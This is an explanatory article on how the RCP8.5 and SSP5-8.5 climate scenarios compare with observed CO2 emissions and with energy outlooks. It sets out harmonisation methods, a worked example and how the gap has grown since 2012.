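# Comparing High-Emissions Climate Scenarios with Observed Emissions and Energy Outlooks

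## What is compared: scenarios, emissions records and energy outlooks

RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 are scenarios that assume no climate policy and in which greenhouse gas emissions climb for most of the twenty-first century. Research teams published the first in 2011 and the second in 2017, as inputs for computer models of the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, took the top of its warming range from RCP8.5 in its Fifth Assessment Report and from SSP5-8.5 in its Sixth. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* that the IPCC only assesses scenarios, which the research community produces. That community left emissions this high out of its newest set of scenarios in 2026, as the science magazine Eos reported.

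Emissions records and energy outlooks each cover some of the same years as the scenarios. An emissions record lists the world's CO2 emissions for each past year, estimated mainly from data on fuel use. Some records count only CO2 from fossil fuels and cement, while others add CO2 from deforestation and other changes in land use. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the oil companies BP and ExxonMobil each publish an energy outlook, usually running to 2040 or 2050. Only the scenarios reach 2100, so their projections for the second half of the century can't be checked directly against the records or outlooks.

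Researchers compare high-emissions scenarios with emissions records and energy outlooks because scientists and governments often use these scenarios to represent a world without climate policy. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) argue in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* that a scenario serves that purpose only to the extent that it captures real trends. If actual emissions are well below those in the scenario, estimates of the damage that climate policy could prevent will probably be too high.

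### From assumptions to warming

An emissions scenario starts as a story about society. In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) based the RCP8.5 scenario on a divided world in which poor countries catch up little with rich ones, countries rely on their own fuels and technology improves slowly. They then quantified this story, with world population reaching 12 billion in 2100 and income per person only about $20,000 in 2005 prices. Energy intensity, the energy needed for each unit of GDP, falls by 0.5% a year, about half the average rate between 1940 and 2000.

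Those numbers go into an integrated assessment model, which represents the economy, energy and land use together and calculates the emissions that follow. The energy model behind RCP8.5, MESSAGE, divides the world into eleven regions and finds the cheapest energy system that meets demand, given what the modellers assume about fuel resources and the cost and performance of each technology. Linked models handle farming and forestry. In the solution for RCP8.5, primary energy use nearly triples over the century and fossil fuels supply most of it. Yearly greenhouse gas emissions reach about 120 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2100, three times the level of 2000. (CO2 equivalent is a common unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of CO2 with a comparable warming effect.)

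*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project (ScenarioMIP) for CMIP6* (O'Neill, 2016) strictly separates whether a model can solve for a scenario from whether the world could follow it. It says that political and social obstacles may block a path that a model can solve for, and that the real world may take paths that no model projected.

A simple climate model then converts the emissions into concentrations of gases in the air, and the concentrations into radiative forcing. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors, measured in watts per square metre (W/m2) relative to pre-industrial conditions. The "8.5" in both names is its level in 2100. RCCAP's *Representative Concentration Pathways* equates that level with a concentration of roughly 1,370 parts per million of CO2 equivalent. Full climate models use the concentrations to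 calculate temperature, rainfall and other variables. With RCP8.5 as input, the Fifth Assessment Report gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C.

The climate models start from prescribed concentrations of the long-lived gases, so their runs do not show how much of the emitted carbon would stay in the air. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave the models the RCP8.5 emissions instead. The CO2 concentration was 44 parts per million higher on average, and forcing reached about 8.75 W/m2. Comparing emissions therefore does not test how emissions translate into concentrations and forcing. A world that emits less than RCP8.5 could still end up closer to the scenario's forcing than its emissions suggest if forests, soils and oceans absorb less carbon than the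 simple model assumes.

The designers of the RCPs also changed the order of the work. Earlier scenario sets began with a storyline and derived emissions and impacts from it. According to CICERO's *A guide to Representative Concentration Pathways*, this "locked in" the social and economic options. Climate modellers needed inputs quickly, so the RCP designers started with four forcing levels (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 W/m2) and picked one published scenario to represent each. Other combinations of population, wealth and fuels could reach the same levels. The number in an RCP's name therefore specifies the forcing in 2100 but not the emissions in earlier years such as 2020 or 2040.

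### RCP8.5 and the "business as usual" label

RCP8.5 is a baseline scenario, meaning one that assumes no climate policy, or none beyond a stated date. Riahi and colleagues did include existing and planned air pollution laws in the scenario, and its sulphur emissions fall steeply even as CO2 rises.

RCP8.5's designers wanted a very high baseline. According to Hausfather, its forcing was near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time, and around 40 published scenarios reached a similar level. The designers did not assign a likelihood to any of the four pathways. The percentile is also not a measure of likelihood, because it ranks RCP8.5 among the scenarios that modelling teams chose to publish, and those teams were exploring assumptions rather than drawing a random sample of possible futures.

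RCP8.5's rank also depends on which collection of scenarios it is compared with. The IPCC gathered a new set for its Fifth Assessment Report, and Burgess and colleagues found that the median CO2 emissions of the baselines in that set were closer to RCP8.5 than to any other RCP. Because there are only four RCPs and they are widely spaced, the median could still be far from RCP8.5. Even so, the finding helps explain why a researcher looking for a no-policy reference would have chosen RCP8.5.

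The wording of the original paper also contributed to the misreading of RCP8.5. Riahi and colleagues called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning one at the upper end of the range of such scenarios, but readers repeated "business as usual" without the qualifier. None of the other three pathways was a baseline, and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which should have provided other baselines, arrived about five years late. Hundreds of papers then presented RCP8.5 as the expected result of doing nothing. Keywan Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the RCPs, told McSweeney and colleagues that the label was "incorrect" and that RCP8.5 had never been a likely outcome.

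Official reports mostly avoided the phrase, but some still compared RCP8.5 with a single lower pathway. Burgess and colleagues point to the IPCC's 2019 report on the ocean and frozen regions, which focused on RCP2.6 and RCP8.5, and to the 2018 US National Climate Assessment, which compared RCP4.5 with RCP8.5. Policy explains only part of the difference between two such pathways, because each came from a different model with its own assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The original plan for the RCPs warned for this reason against treating the difference as the benefit of climate policy, but readers can easily make that mistake.

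### How SSP5-8.5 differs

The SSPs are five stories about how societies might develop, which modellers can combine with different levels of climate policy. In SSP5-8.5, the first number identifies the story and the second the forcing level. O'Neill says the fifth story was chosen because it was the only one whose emissions were high enough to reach 8.5 W/m2. A middle-of-the-road story without climate policy led to about 6.5 W/m2 in the main model run, and to no more than 7.3 W/m2 in the others.

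*Fossil-fueled development (SSP5)* (Kriegler, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) describes a future almost opposite to that of RCP8.5. Markets are global, education and health improve fast, poor countries catch up with rich ones, and people everywhere adopt energy-intensive lifestyles that run on plentiful fossil fuels. Population peaks at about 8.6 billion around mid-century and then declines. The table compares the two scenarios, using figures from Riahi and colleagues for RCP8.5, Kriegler and colleagues for SSP5-8.5, and McSweeney and colleagues for the warming.

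| | RCP8.5 | SSP5-8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | MESSAGE | REMIND-MAgPIE |
| World population in 2100 | 12 billion | 7.4 billion |
| World GDP in 2100 | about $250 trillion (2005 dollars) | about $1,000 trillion (purchasing power parity) |
| Greenhouse gas emissions late in the century | about 120 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year | about 150 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year |
| Forcing in 2100 | 8.5 W/m2 | 8.7 W/m2 |
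| Best estimate of warming by 2081–2100 | 4.3°C | 4.4°C |

The two GDP figures use different units, so the real difference in wealth is less than fourfold, though still large. The warming estimates come from two generations of climate models.

RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 reach nearly the same forcing with a different mix of gases. CO2 emissions are around 20% higher in SSP5-8.5 than in RCP8.5 by the end of the century, mainly because SSP5-8.5 burns more coal. RCP8.5 makes up much of the difference with methane and nitrous oxide, since feeding its 12 billion people takes more livestock, rice and fertiliser. In SSP5-8.5, methane emissions peak around 2040 as livestock farming becomes more productive and, later, gas production falls. Its nitrous oxide emissions level off in the second half of the century. Most comparisons with observed emissions look only at CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, so they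 leave out a larger share of the forcing in RCP8.5 than in SSP5-8.5.

### Lines and envelopes

SSP5-8.5 is a single line on a chart, but it is only one version of the SSP5 story. Four integrated assessment models worked from that story without climate policy, and their greenhouse gas emissions late in the century ranged from about 125 to 150 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year. Climate models take too much computing time to run every version, so the scenario teams chose one model run per story as its marker, for use wherever researchers cannot handle the full set. SSP5 has the highest emissions of the stories, and its marker, from Kriegler and colleagues' REMIND-MAgPIE model, has higher CO2 emissions than most of the other SSP5 versions.

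RCP8.5 is also one run of one model. If observed emissions fall below those in RCP8.5, the world has departed from that run, but not necessarily from what modellers expected without climate policy. Checking against those wider expectations requires an envelope, which is the range between the lowest and highest values in a whole set of scenarios for each year.

Studies mostly use two scenario ranges. One comes from the baselines in the Fifth Assessment database, which holds 1,184 scenarios, including those with climate policy. The other comes from the SSP baselines, which run from about 5.0 to 8.5 W/m2 in 2100. SSP5-8.5 is at the top of this second range, and SSP3-7.0, another baseline that climate modellers use, is near the middle.

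One extreme run can stretch an envelope, and a team that submits ten runs is counted ten times. Burgess and colleagues partly address the first problem by showing the range of the middle half of the scenarios as well as the full range. Kriegler and colleagues add that the SSP5 range may widen as modellers run the storyline in more models, so the edge of an envelope marks the limit of what modellers have tried so far.

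### Scenarios, projections, forecasts and outlooks

A scenario is a consistent set of assumptions about the future. A projection is what a model calculates from those assumptions, such as the emissions that would result if population reached 12 billion and technology improved slowly. A forecast states what its author expects to actually happen. Kriegler and colleagues write that nobody should read the SSP5 scenarios as a prediction, and the designers of the RCPs said the same of theirs.

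Emissions far below a forecast show that the forecast was wrong, whereas a scenario's calculation can still be sound even if its assumptions have not held and it may be a poor reference for policy. Burgess and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes want an intentionally extreme case, and they would judge it differently from a scenario meant to inform policy. For instance, a physicist studying the effect of warming on storms may prefer RCP8.5, whether or not the world is heading there, because a strong signal is easier to distinguish from natural variability.

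Energy outlooks are more like forecasts, and readers often treat them that way, but many are also conditional. The IEA's Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in force, and its Stated Policies Scenario adds those that governments have put forward. Each projects the consequences of a given set of policies, without assuming that governments will stop at those policies. Neither is a no-policy baseline, so some of the gap between them and RCP8.5 may reflect laws that they include and RCP8.5 leaves out.

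Other outlooks start from a goal, such as a limit on warming, and work backward to an energy system that would meet it. Modellers do the same when they add climate policy to SSP5. They fix a forcing level for 2100 and find the carbon price that would cut emissions enough to reach it. The result shows what reaching the goal would require, whether or not anyone is pursuing it. Comparing a target-driven outlook with RCP8.5 therefore shows how much would have to change, but not where emissions are heading. For that reason, Burgess and colleagues used the outlook scenarios closest to business as usual.

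## Putting the figures on a common basis

A chart that compares RCP8.5 with measured emissions or with an energy outlook usually combines databases that differ in coverage, units and starting year. Harmonisation means adjusting the series until they cover the same gases and sources and start from the same value. Coverage has to be matched first, because if an analyst scales two series to the same starting value while one leaves out cement, the mismatch disappears in the starting year but returns later if cement and fuel emissions grow at different rates.

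### Matching the sources of emissions

Some series count only the CO2 from burning fuel. Others add industrial processes, mainly cement making, where heating limestone releases CO2 regardless of the fuel used. The broadest series also include emissions from land-use change.

Burgess and colleagues faced this problem because the scenario databases combine emissions from fossil fuels and industrial processes in one total, while energy outlooks report fossil fuel emissions alone. Without an adjustment, the outlook is too low by the amount of the process emissions, so the gap below the scenario looks too wide. Process emissions total around 2 billion tonnes a year, judging by the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), which reports that they fell by roughly 2%, or about 40 million tonnes, in 2025.

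Burgess and colleagues aligned the scenario and outlook figures using a harmonisation procedure from Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (2017). An analyst can make this kind of adjustment by subtracting process emissions from the scenario, if its database lists them separately, or by adding an estimate of them to the outlook. Adding them requires an assumption about future cement production, which most outlooks do not provide.

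Land use is a bigger source, at more than 4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Including it in observed emissions but not in the scenario can hide much of a gap between the two. The IEA does not project land-use emissions, so including them in its outlooks requires a projection from another source, and researchers have disagreed about which one to use.

Three smaller items can also cause errors:

- **Cement uptake.** Cement slowly reabsorbs CO2 from the air. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* explains that the Global Carbon Budget, a yearly account of CO2 sources and sinks, subtracts this uptake from fossil emissions. It comes to about 0.7 billion tonnes a year.
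- **Flaring.** Oil producers burn off gas that they cannot sell or use. The IEA includes the resulting CO2 in its headline total for 2025 but leaves it out of most other figures in the same report.
- **International transport.** Fuel for international ships and aircraft belongs to no single country, so a world total made by adding up regions may omit it. In the tables of Raimi, Joiner and colleagues (2026), in *Global Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA's Current Policies Scenario has world emissions of 37.8 billion tonnes in 2050, but the regions add up to only 36.0 billion. Most of the difference is probably this fuel, which the IEA reports separately. ExxonMobil assigns it to regions, and its regional figures add up to the world total.

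### Four totals for 2025

The Global Carbon Project, the research network that produces the Global Carbon Budget, first projected fossil CO2 emissions for 2025 in *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025). A year later, its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projected 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, down 0.4% from 2025, which implies about 38.4 billion tonnes for 2025. The table compares these figures with the IEA's.

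| Source | CO2 in 2025 (billion tonnes) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Global Carbon Project, November 2025 | 38.1 | Coal, oil, gas and cement, minus uptake by cement |
| Global Carbon Project, November 2026 | about 38.4 | The same |
| Global Carbon Project, November 2026, with land use | 42.8 | The same, plus land-use change |
| IEA, 2026 | nearly 38.4 | Fuel combustion, industrial processes and flaring |

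The two figures of 38.4 billion tonnes agree partly by coincidence. Without the deduction for cement uptake, the Global Carbon Project's figure would be about 39.1 billion tonnes. The two organisations also use different energy statistics.

The upward revision of 0.3 billion tonnes is about twice the 145 million tonnes of growth that the IEA reports for all of 2025. Revisions of this size are normal because nobody measures global emissions directly. According to *Annual estimates of global and national CO2 emissions from fossil fuels*, most inventories rely on statistics on fuel production, trade and use, which agencies typically collect through yearly questionnaires. The estimate for land-use emissions rose by a similar amount, from a first projection of 4.1 billion tonnes to an implied 4.4 billion.

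Estimates of emissions growth agree less well than estimates of the total. The Global Carbon Project first projected that fossil CO2 would rise by 1.1% in 2025. The IEA puts the rise at about 0.4%, and *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.7%. The choice of record could therefore change a comparison that depends on the latest year's growth.

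Figures can also be mislabeled. Raimi and colleagues, at the research institute Resources for the Future, put world CO2 emissions in 2024 at 38.2 billion tonnes in a table based mainly on IEA data and at 35.5 billion in one based on Energy Institute data. Both tables are labeled as excluding industrial processes, but the higher value nearly matches the IEA's total with processes and flaring, so it probably includes them. Emissions in the IEA's Current Policies Scenario fall by 1% between 2024 and 2050 if they start from the higher value, but rise by 6% if they start from the lower one.

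### Matching units and years

The RCP database lists emissions in tonnes of carbon, while most outlooks use tonnes of CO2. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a CO2 molecule 44, so multiplying tonnes of carbon by 44/12, or about 3.667, gives tonnes of CO2. Without this step, a scenario's emissions would look little more than a quarter as large as they are. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* uses a factor of 3.664, a difference too small to see on a chart.

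A scenario plotted in CO2 equivalent looks too high beside a record of CO2 alone. Some of BP's projections include methane as well as CO2, and Raimi and colleagues leave out the ones where they cannot separate the two.

Scenario databases usually give values only every five or ten years, so the years in between need interpolation. In RCP8.5, fossil fuels and industry emit 11.54 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020 and 13.84 billion in 2030. Linear interpolation gives 46.5 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. Assuming a constant growth rate instead, as Burgess and colleagues do for GDP, gives 46.3 billion.

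Comparing values from different years causes a larger error. If the record ends in 2017 and the scenario's next value is for 2020, a scenario that grows by 2.5% a year gains almost 8% over those three years. Burgess and colleagues had data with these end dates and avoided the problem by comparing average yearly growth instead of levels. National statistics that follow a fiscal year must also be converted to calendar years.

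### Choosing a base year and an adjustment

Even after these steps, two series rarely have the same value in the year the comparison starts. To align them, an analyst can add the same number of tonnes to every year of one series (an offset) or multiply every year by the same factor (a ratio). An offset keeps the series' growth in tonnes, while a ratio keeps its percentage growth. If a fast-growing scenario starts too high, the ratio lowers its later values more than the offset does.

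The other option is to ignore levels and compare growth rates. Burgess and colleagues calculate the average growth rate *g*, in percent a year, of a quantity *X* between 2005 and year *t* as

g = 100 × [ln(X in year t) − ln(X in 2005)] / (t − 2005)

They then subtract the observed rate from the projected one. For a given base year, this ranks scenarios in the same order as a ratio adjustment would, because both remove the difference in starting levels.

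The base year matters more than the type of adjustment. An early base year, such as 2005, keeps in the comparison any gap that has opened since the scenario began. Moving the base year to 2025 lowers the scenario to the observed level and erases the gap that had built up by then. The comparison then covers only future growth, which is useful for some purposes but can't show whether the scenario has been accurate so far.

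The end year can also change the result. *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2°C and 3°C of warming* (Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie, 2022) selected scenarios whose emissions growth since 2005 was close to the observed rate. When the comparison ended in 2020, the highest selected scenarios emitted about 60 to 80 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100. Ending it in 2019, before the pandemic cut emissions, raised this to about 70 to 100 billion. Starting in 2005 also excluded 114 of the 1,184 scenarios in the Fifth Assessment database and 22 of the 127 SSP scenarios, because they had no value for that year.

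Some published scenarios have already been harmonised. Gidden (2019) describes how researchers adjusted the nine scenarios for CMIP6, the previous round of coordinated climate-model experiments, so that they joined the historical data smoothly. The SSP5-8.5 emissions in climate-model input files can therefore differ from those in the original REMIND-MAgPIE run, and anyone charting them should state which version they used.

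### A worked example

For 2050, the RCP database gives RCP8.5 emissions of 20.2 billion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels and industry. Raimi and colleagues list the projection for the same year in ExxonMobil's 2025 outlook as 26.8 billion tonnes of CO2 from fuel combustion. The table shows, in billion tonnes, how the gap between the two changes with each step.

| Step | RCP8.5 | ExxonMobil | Gap |
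|---|---|---|---|
| Use the figures as listed | 20.2 (carbon) | 26.8 (CO2) | −6.6 |
| Convert carbon to CO2 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 47.3 |
| Add 2 billion tonnes of process emissions to the outlook | 74.1 | 28.8 | 45.3 |
| Then lower RCP8.5 to 38.4 in 2025 by an offset | 66.0 | 28.8 | 37.2 |
| Or lower RCP8.5 to 38.4 in 2025 by a ratio | 61.2 | 28.8 | 32.4 |

Before the unit conversion, the outlook appears to be above RCP8.5. Process emissions, which are held constant to 2050 at the IEA-based estimate for 2025, matter much less here. If they fell at the same rate as ExxonMobil's combustion emissions instead, they would be about 1.5 billion tonnes, and the gap would widen by half a billion tonnes. An error of 2 billion tonnes would matter far more in a comparison for 2025, when the scenario and the record are only about 8 billion tonnes apart.

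The last two rows are alternatives and assume that ExxonMobil's adjusted series also starts at 38.4 billion tonnes in 2025. RCP8.5 is at 46.5 billion that year, so the offset subtracts 8.1 billion from every later value. The ratio multiplies every later value by 38.4/46.5, or about 0.83. From 2025 to 2050, emissions rise by 1.86% a year in RCP8.5 and fall by 1.15% a year in the outlook, a difference of 3 percentage points.

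All three harmonised gaps, from 32 to 45 billion tonnes, are arithmetically correct. The largest is the full difference between the two projections in 2050, including the gap that already existed in 2025. The two smaller ones measure only what the projections' different growth after 2025 would add. An author who quotes one of these gaps needs to say which one it is.

### Aligning energy and GDP

Comparing emissions requires only emissions data, but explaining a gap usually requires more. Researchers split emissions into factors such as energy intensity (energy used per unit of GDP) and carbon intensity (CO2 emitted per unit of energy). Both depend on how a source counts primary energy, which is the energy in natural resources before conversion into electricity or fuel. If two outlooks describe the same energy system, with the same CO2 emissions and GDP, but one counts 10% less primary energy,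 its carbon intensity will appear 11% higher and its energy intensity 10% lower.

*Global Energy Outlooks Comparison Methods* (Newell, Iler and Raimi, 2018) describes how Resources for the Future aligns outlooks. The method first converts all figures to quadrillion British thermal units (QBtu), each a little more than one exajoule. It then corrects for differences in how much energy each organisation assumes is in a barrel of oil or a cubic metre of gas. The EIA uses the gross heating value, which includes heat recoverable from water vapour in the exhaust, while the IEA uses the lower net value.

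Newell and colleagues find the correction by dividing each outlook's energy figure by its physical quantity. For liquid fuels, this gives 1.832 QBtu a year per million barrels a day for the IEA and 2.001 for the EIA. The EIA's correction factor is the first number divided by the second, or 0.9156, and BP's, calculated the same way, is 1.012. For 2015, the EIA reports 190.6 QBtu of liquids and BP the equivalent of 171.9, a difference of 11%. The corrected figures are 174.5 and 173.9, which fits the nearly identical number of barrels in the two outlooks.

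The EIA and BP leave out wood, dung and other traditional biomass that people gather for themselves, so their totals for world primary energy are 8 to 13% lower than those of organisations that include these fuels.

Nuclear and renewable electricity have no obvious primary energy value. A coal plant loses much of its fuel's energy as waste heat, while a wind turbine burns no fuel. Some sources count only the electricity the turbine produces, and others count the fuel a thermal plant would have needed to generate the same amount. Newell and colleagues found that switching conventions can lower the figure for a particular energy source by 65% or raise it by 280%. After all the adjustments, the outlooks agreed to within 1.5% for most fuels in 2015.

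Ritchie and Dowlatabadi chose not to harmonise primary energy. They studied oil, gas and coal, on which agencies agree more closely, and they thought the model scenarios were too poorly documented for a reliable correction. The 11% difference in liquids shows that fossil fuel figures can also need adjusting. But a difference of that size would hardly affect their main comparison, because coal production grows by 140 to 400% over the century in the middle 60% of the scenarios they examined.

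GDP poses a similar problem because there are two common ways to add up national economies. Market exchange rates convert each currency at its trading price. Purchasing power parity adjusts for local prices, which gives more weight to poor countries, where a dollar buys more. For example, a world might consist of a rich economy worth 100 that grows by 1% a year and a poor one that grows by 5%. World growth is 2.3% if the poor economy is worth 50 at market rates and 3% if it is worth 100 at purchasing power parity, although production is the same in both cases.

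The Fifth Assessment database measures GDP at market exchange rates, while the SSP database uses purchasing power parity. The IEA publishes past GDP in both measures, so Burgess and colleagues could compare each database with matching observations. The IEA's projections use only purchasing power parity, and the authors warn that this makes comparisons with the Fifth Assessment scenarios imperfect. The mismatch exaggerates how fast GDP grows and energy intensity falls in the IEA's projections relative to those scenarios.

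### Checking a published chart

- Make sure that all the lines cover the same sources. Look especially for industrial processes and land use.
- Check whether the axis shows carbon, CO2 or CO2 equivalent. Global fossil emissions in 2025 should appear as roughly 10.5 billion tonnes of carbon or 38.4 billion tonnes of CO2.
- Find the year in which the lines meet. If it is recent, the chart leaves out any earlier divergence.
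- Look up the edition of the emissions record, and whether its last point is an estimate or a projection.
- See whether the comparison starts or ends in an unusual year such as 2020.
- If the chart shows energy or GDP, look for a note on how the authors counted renewables and traditional biomass, and on which GDP measure they used.

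## Comparing the scenarios with observed emissions

Observed fossil CO2 emissions were slightly higher than those in RCP8.5 until 2012 and have been lower every year since. By 2025, emissions in the scenario were 7.4 billion tonnes, or 19%, above observed emissions. The table shows both at five-year intervals, in billion tonnes of CO2.

| Year | Observed | RCP8.5 | RCP8.5 minus observed | Gap as a share of observed |
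|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 29.6 | 29.2 | −0.4 | −1% |
| 2010 | 33.3 | 32.7 | −0.6 | −2% |
| 2015 | 35.4 | 37.5 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 2020 | 35.2 | 42.3 | 7.1 | 20% |
| 2025 | 39.1 | 46.5 | 7.4 | 19% |

The observed values up to 2020 come from *Global Carbon Budget 2025*. The 2025 value is the 2024 figure from the same series plus the 1.2% growth reported in *Global Carbon Budget 2026*. The RCP database lists RCP8.5 emissions for 2005, 2010 and 2020, and the values for 2015 and 2025 are linear interpolations.

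The observed figures do not subtract the CO2 that cement absorbs, because RCP8.5 does not subtract it either. If they did, the gap in 2025 would be 8.1 billion tonnes. Leaving cement uptake out also makes it safer to combine two editions of the budget. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), the new edition raised past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because researchers now think cement absorbs less CO2.

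### How the gap opened

In 2012 the world emitted 35.0 billion tonnes, compared with 34.6 billion in RCP8.5. In 2013 it emitted 35.3 billion tonnes, below the scenario's 35.6 billion. The exact year of the crossing is not very meaningful, because it depends on the estimate of 2005 emissions used as the scenario's starting point. That estimate has risen slightly since the RCPs were designed, and scaling RCP8.5 up to match it moves the crossing to 2012.

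Observed emissions then hardly changed until 2016, while emissions in RCP8.5 kept rising by almost a billion tonnes a year. The gap was 4.2 billion tonnes in 2019 and 7.1 billion in 2020, when the pandemic cut observed emissions by about 5%. Observed emissions passed their 2019 level in 2022, but emissions in RCP8.5 had risen by 2.6 billion tonnes since 2019, so the gap was still 6.4 billion tonnes.

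The Global Carbon Budget gives its estimates of fossil emissions an uncertainty of about 5% (one standard deviation), or roughly 2 billion tonnes in 2025. The gap was about equal to the uncertainty in 2015 and nearly four times the uncertainty in 2025. Much of the error probably affects every year in the same direction, so growth over a decade is more certain than the level in any one year.

SSP5-8.5 needs a separate comparison because the version used in climate models starts in 2015. Researchers joined it to the historical data in that year, so it can diverge from the record only after that. The next table shows total CO2 emissions, including those from land-use change, in billion tonnes.

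| | 2015 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 39.2 | 49.5 | 2.3% |
| Observed | about 41.5 | 42.8 | 0.3% |

The scenario's 2025 value is interpolated between 43.7 billion tonnes in 2020 and 55.3 billion in 2030. The observed 2015 value is calculated backward from the 2025 value, using the average growth that the Global Carbon Project reports for the past decade.

On these figures, SSP5-8.5 was 6.7 billion tonnes, or 16%, above observed emissions in 2025. This gap understates the divergence, since the scenario starts more than 2 billion tonnes below the current estimate for 2015. The likely reason is that researchers have revised the historical data since they built the scenario. If both series start from the current estimate, the gap in 2025 is between 9 and 10 billion tonnes, depending on whether the adjustment adds a fixed amount to the scenario or multiplies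 it by a fixed ratio.

Total CO2 emissions are less certain than fossil CO2 emissions alone. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* gives total emissions in 2025 an uncertainty of 3.2 billion tonnes, most of which comes from land use. The difference in growth is still large. Emissions rise by a quarter over ten years in SSP5-8.5, while observed emissions rose by about 3%.

### When emissions tracked the high end

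Researchers in the 2000s had good reason to worry that the scenarios were too low. *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions* (Raupach et al., 2007) found that growth in fossil CO2 had sped up from 1.1% a year in the 1990s to more than 3% a year between 2000 and 2004. That was faster than in the most fossil-intensive scenario the IPCC had developed in the late 1990s. None of those scenarios included climate policy, so emissions were growing faster than modellers had expected even with no effort to limit them.

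Later revisions still show that emissions growth sped up. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* puts growth in fossil CO2 emissions at 1.0% a year from 1990 to 1999 and 2.9% a year from 2000 to 2004. The rapid growth continued after Raupach and colleagues published their paper. Emissions in 2010 were 31% higher than in 2000, despite a fall during the financial crisis.

RCP8.5 came out at the end of this period. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, recall that clean energy was expensive at the time, electric cars hardly existed, and a century of rising coal, oil and gas use did not seem far-fetched.

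In *The challenge to keep global warming below 2 °C*, Peters and colleagues (2013) extended the comparison to the four new pathways, the RCPs. They found that emissions were still tracking the high end of the scenarios and were closest to RCP8.5. Seven years later, Glen Peters, the paper's lead author, joined Zeke Hausfather in arguing that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5 as business as usual. The two positions are consistent because emissions had changed course in the meantime.

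The match with RCP8.5 was accurate, but it was weak evidence about the longer term. All four RCPs start from the same emissions in 2005 and take time to separate. In 2010 they ranged only from 31.2 to 32.7 billion tonnes, and one standard deviation of uncertainty in the observed total was slightly more than that 1.5 billion tonne spread. Observed emissions were above all four pathways, so the highest, RCP8.5, was the closest.

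It took several more years of data to tell the pathways apart. By 2025 they ranged from about 30 to 46.5 billion tonnes. RCP4.5, a scenario with climate policy, reached about 38 billion tonnes and was now the closest to observed emissions. This match also covers only one variable over two decades, so it does not mean that the world has adopted the policies in RCP4.5 or will follow its later decline.

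The early papers also compared emissions with the "high end" of different sets of scenarios. Raupach and colleagues used only no-policy scenarios. Three of the four RCPs assume that governments limit emissions, so emissions in a world without strong climate policy should be near the top of the RCP range. Emissions near the top of a no-policy range are more alarming, because they exceed what most modellers expected without any policy.

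### The slowdown after 2013

The slowdown is easier to see in total CO2 emissions than in fossil CO2 emissions. *Plateauing CO2 emissions have slowed atmospheric growth* (Hausfather, 2026) compares the trends before and after 2013. Total emissions rose by more than 20% in the 2000s, or about 2.2% a year, but are now only 3% higher than in 2013. Thirteen years of growth at the earlier rate would have raised them by about a third.

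Fossil emissions alone grew by about 11% between 2013 and 2025, but falling land-use emissions offset much of this increase in the total. Carbon Brief reports that land-use emissions averaged 4.9 billion tonnes a year in 2016–2025, around 21% less than in the previous decade, which implies an earlier average of about 6.2 billion.

Whether emissions have "plateaued" therefore depends partly on land-use emissions, the least certain component. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* gives them an uncertainty of more than half their value in 2025. The slowdown is more certain because it also appears in fossil emissions, whose average growth fell from 2.7% a year in 2000–2010 to 0.9% a year in 2013–2025.

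CO2 in the air has risen more slowly than it would have if the earlier growth had continued. Hausfather also estimated that slower growth in fossil emissions accounts for around 78% of the difference and lower land-use emissions for 22%. Land use matters more to the claim that emissions are flat than to the claim that they are well below their previous path.

This analysis compares emissions with a continuation of their own past trend. RCP8.5 is a different benchmark, but it happens to be similar for these years because fossil emissions in the scenario grow by 2.6% a year in the 2010s, close to the observed rate of the 2000s.

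### How the choice of years changes the result

Observed emissions can appear to have grown faster or slower than in RCP8.5, depending on which start and end years an analyst chooses. The table gives average growth in fossil CO2 emissions in percent per year, calculated with the logarithmic formula from Burgess and colleagues.

| Period | Observed | RCP8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
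| 2005–2012 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2005–2019 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 2005–2020 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 2005–2025 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 2019–2025 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 2020–2025 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

A comparison ending in 2012 would have found no divergence. Extending it to 2019 gives a shortfall of 0.9 percentage points a year, and extending it to 2020, during the pandemic, raises the shortfall to 1.3 points. The 2025 result is again 0.9 points.

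The last row is the most misleading. Since 2020, emissions have grown slightly faster than in RCP8.5, although they remain far below it. Most of this growth was recovery from the pandemic. Since 2019, emissions have grown less than half as fast as in RCP8.5.

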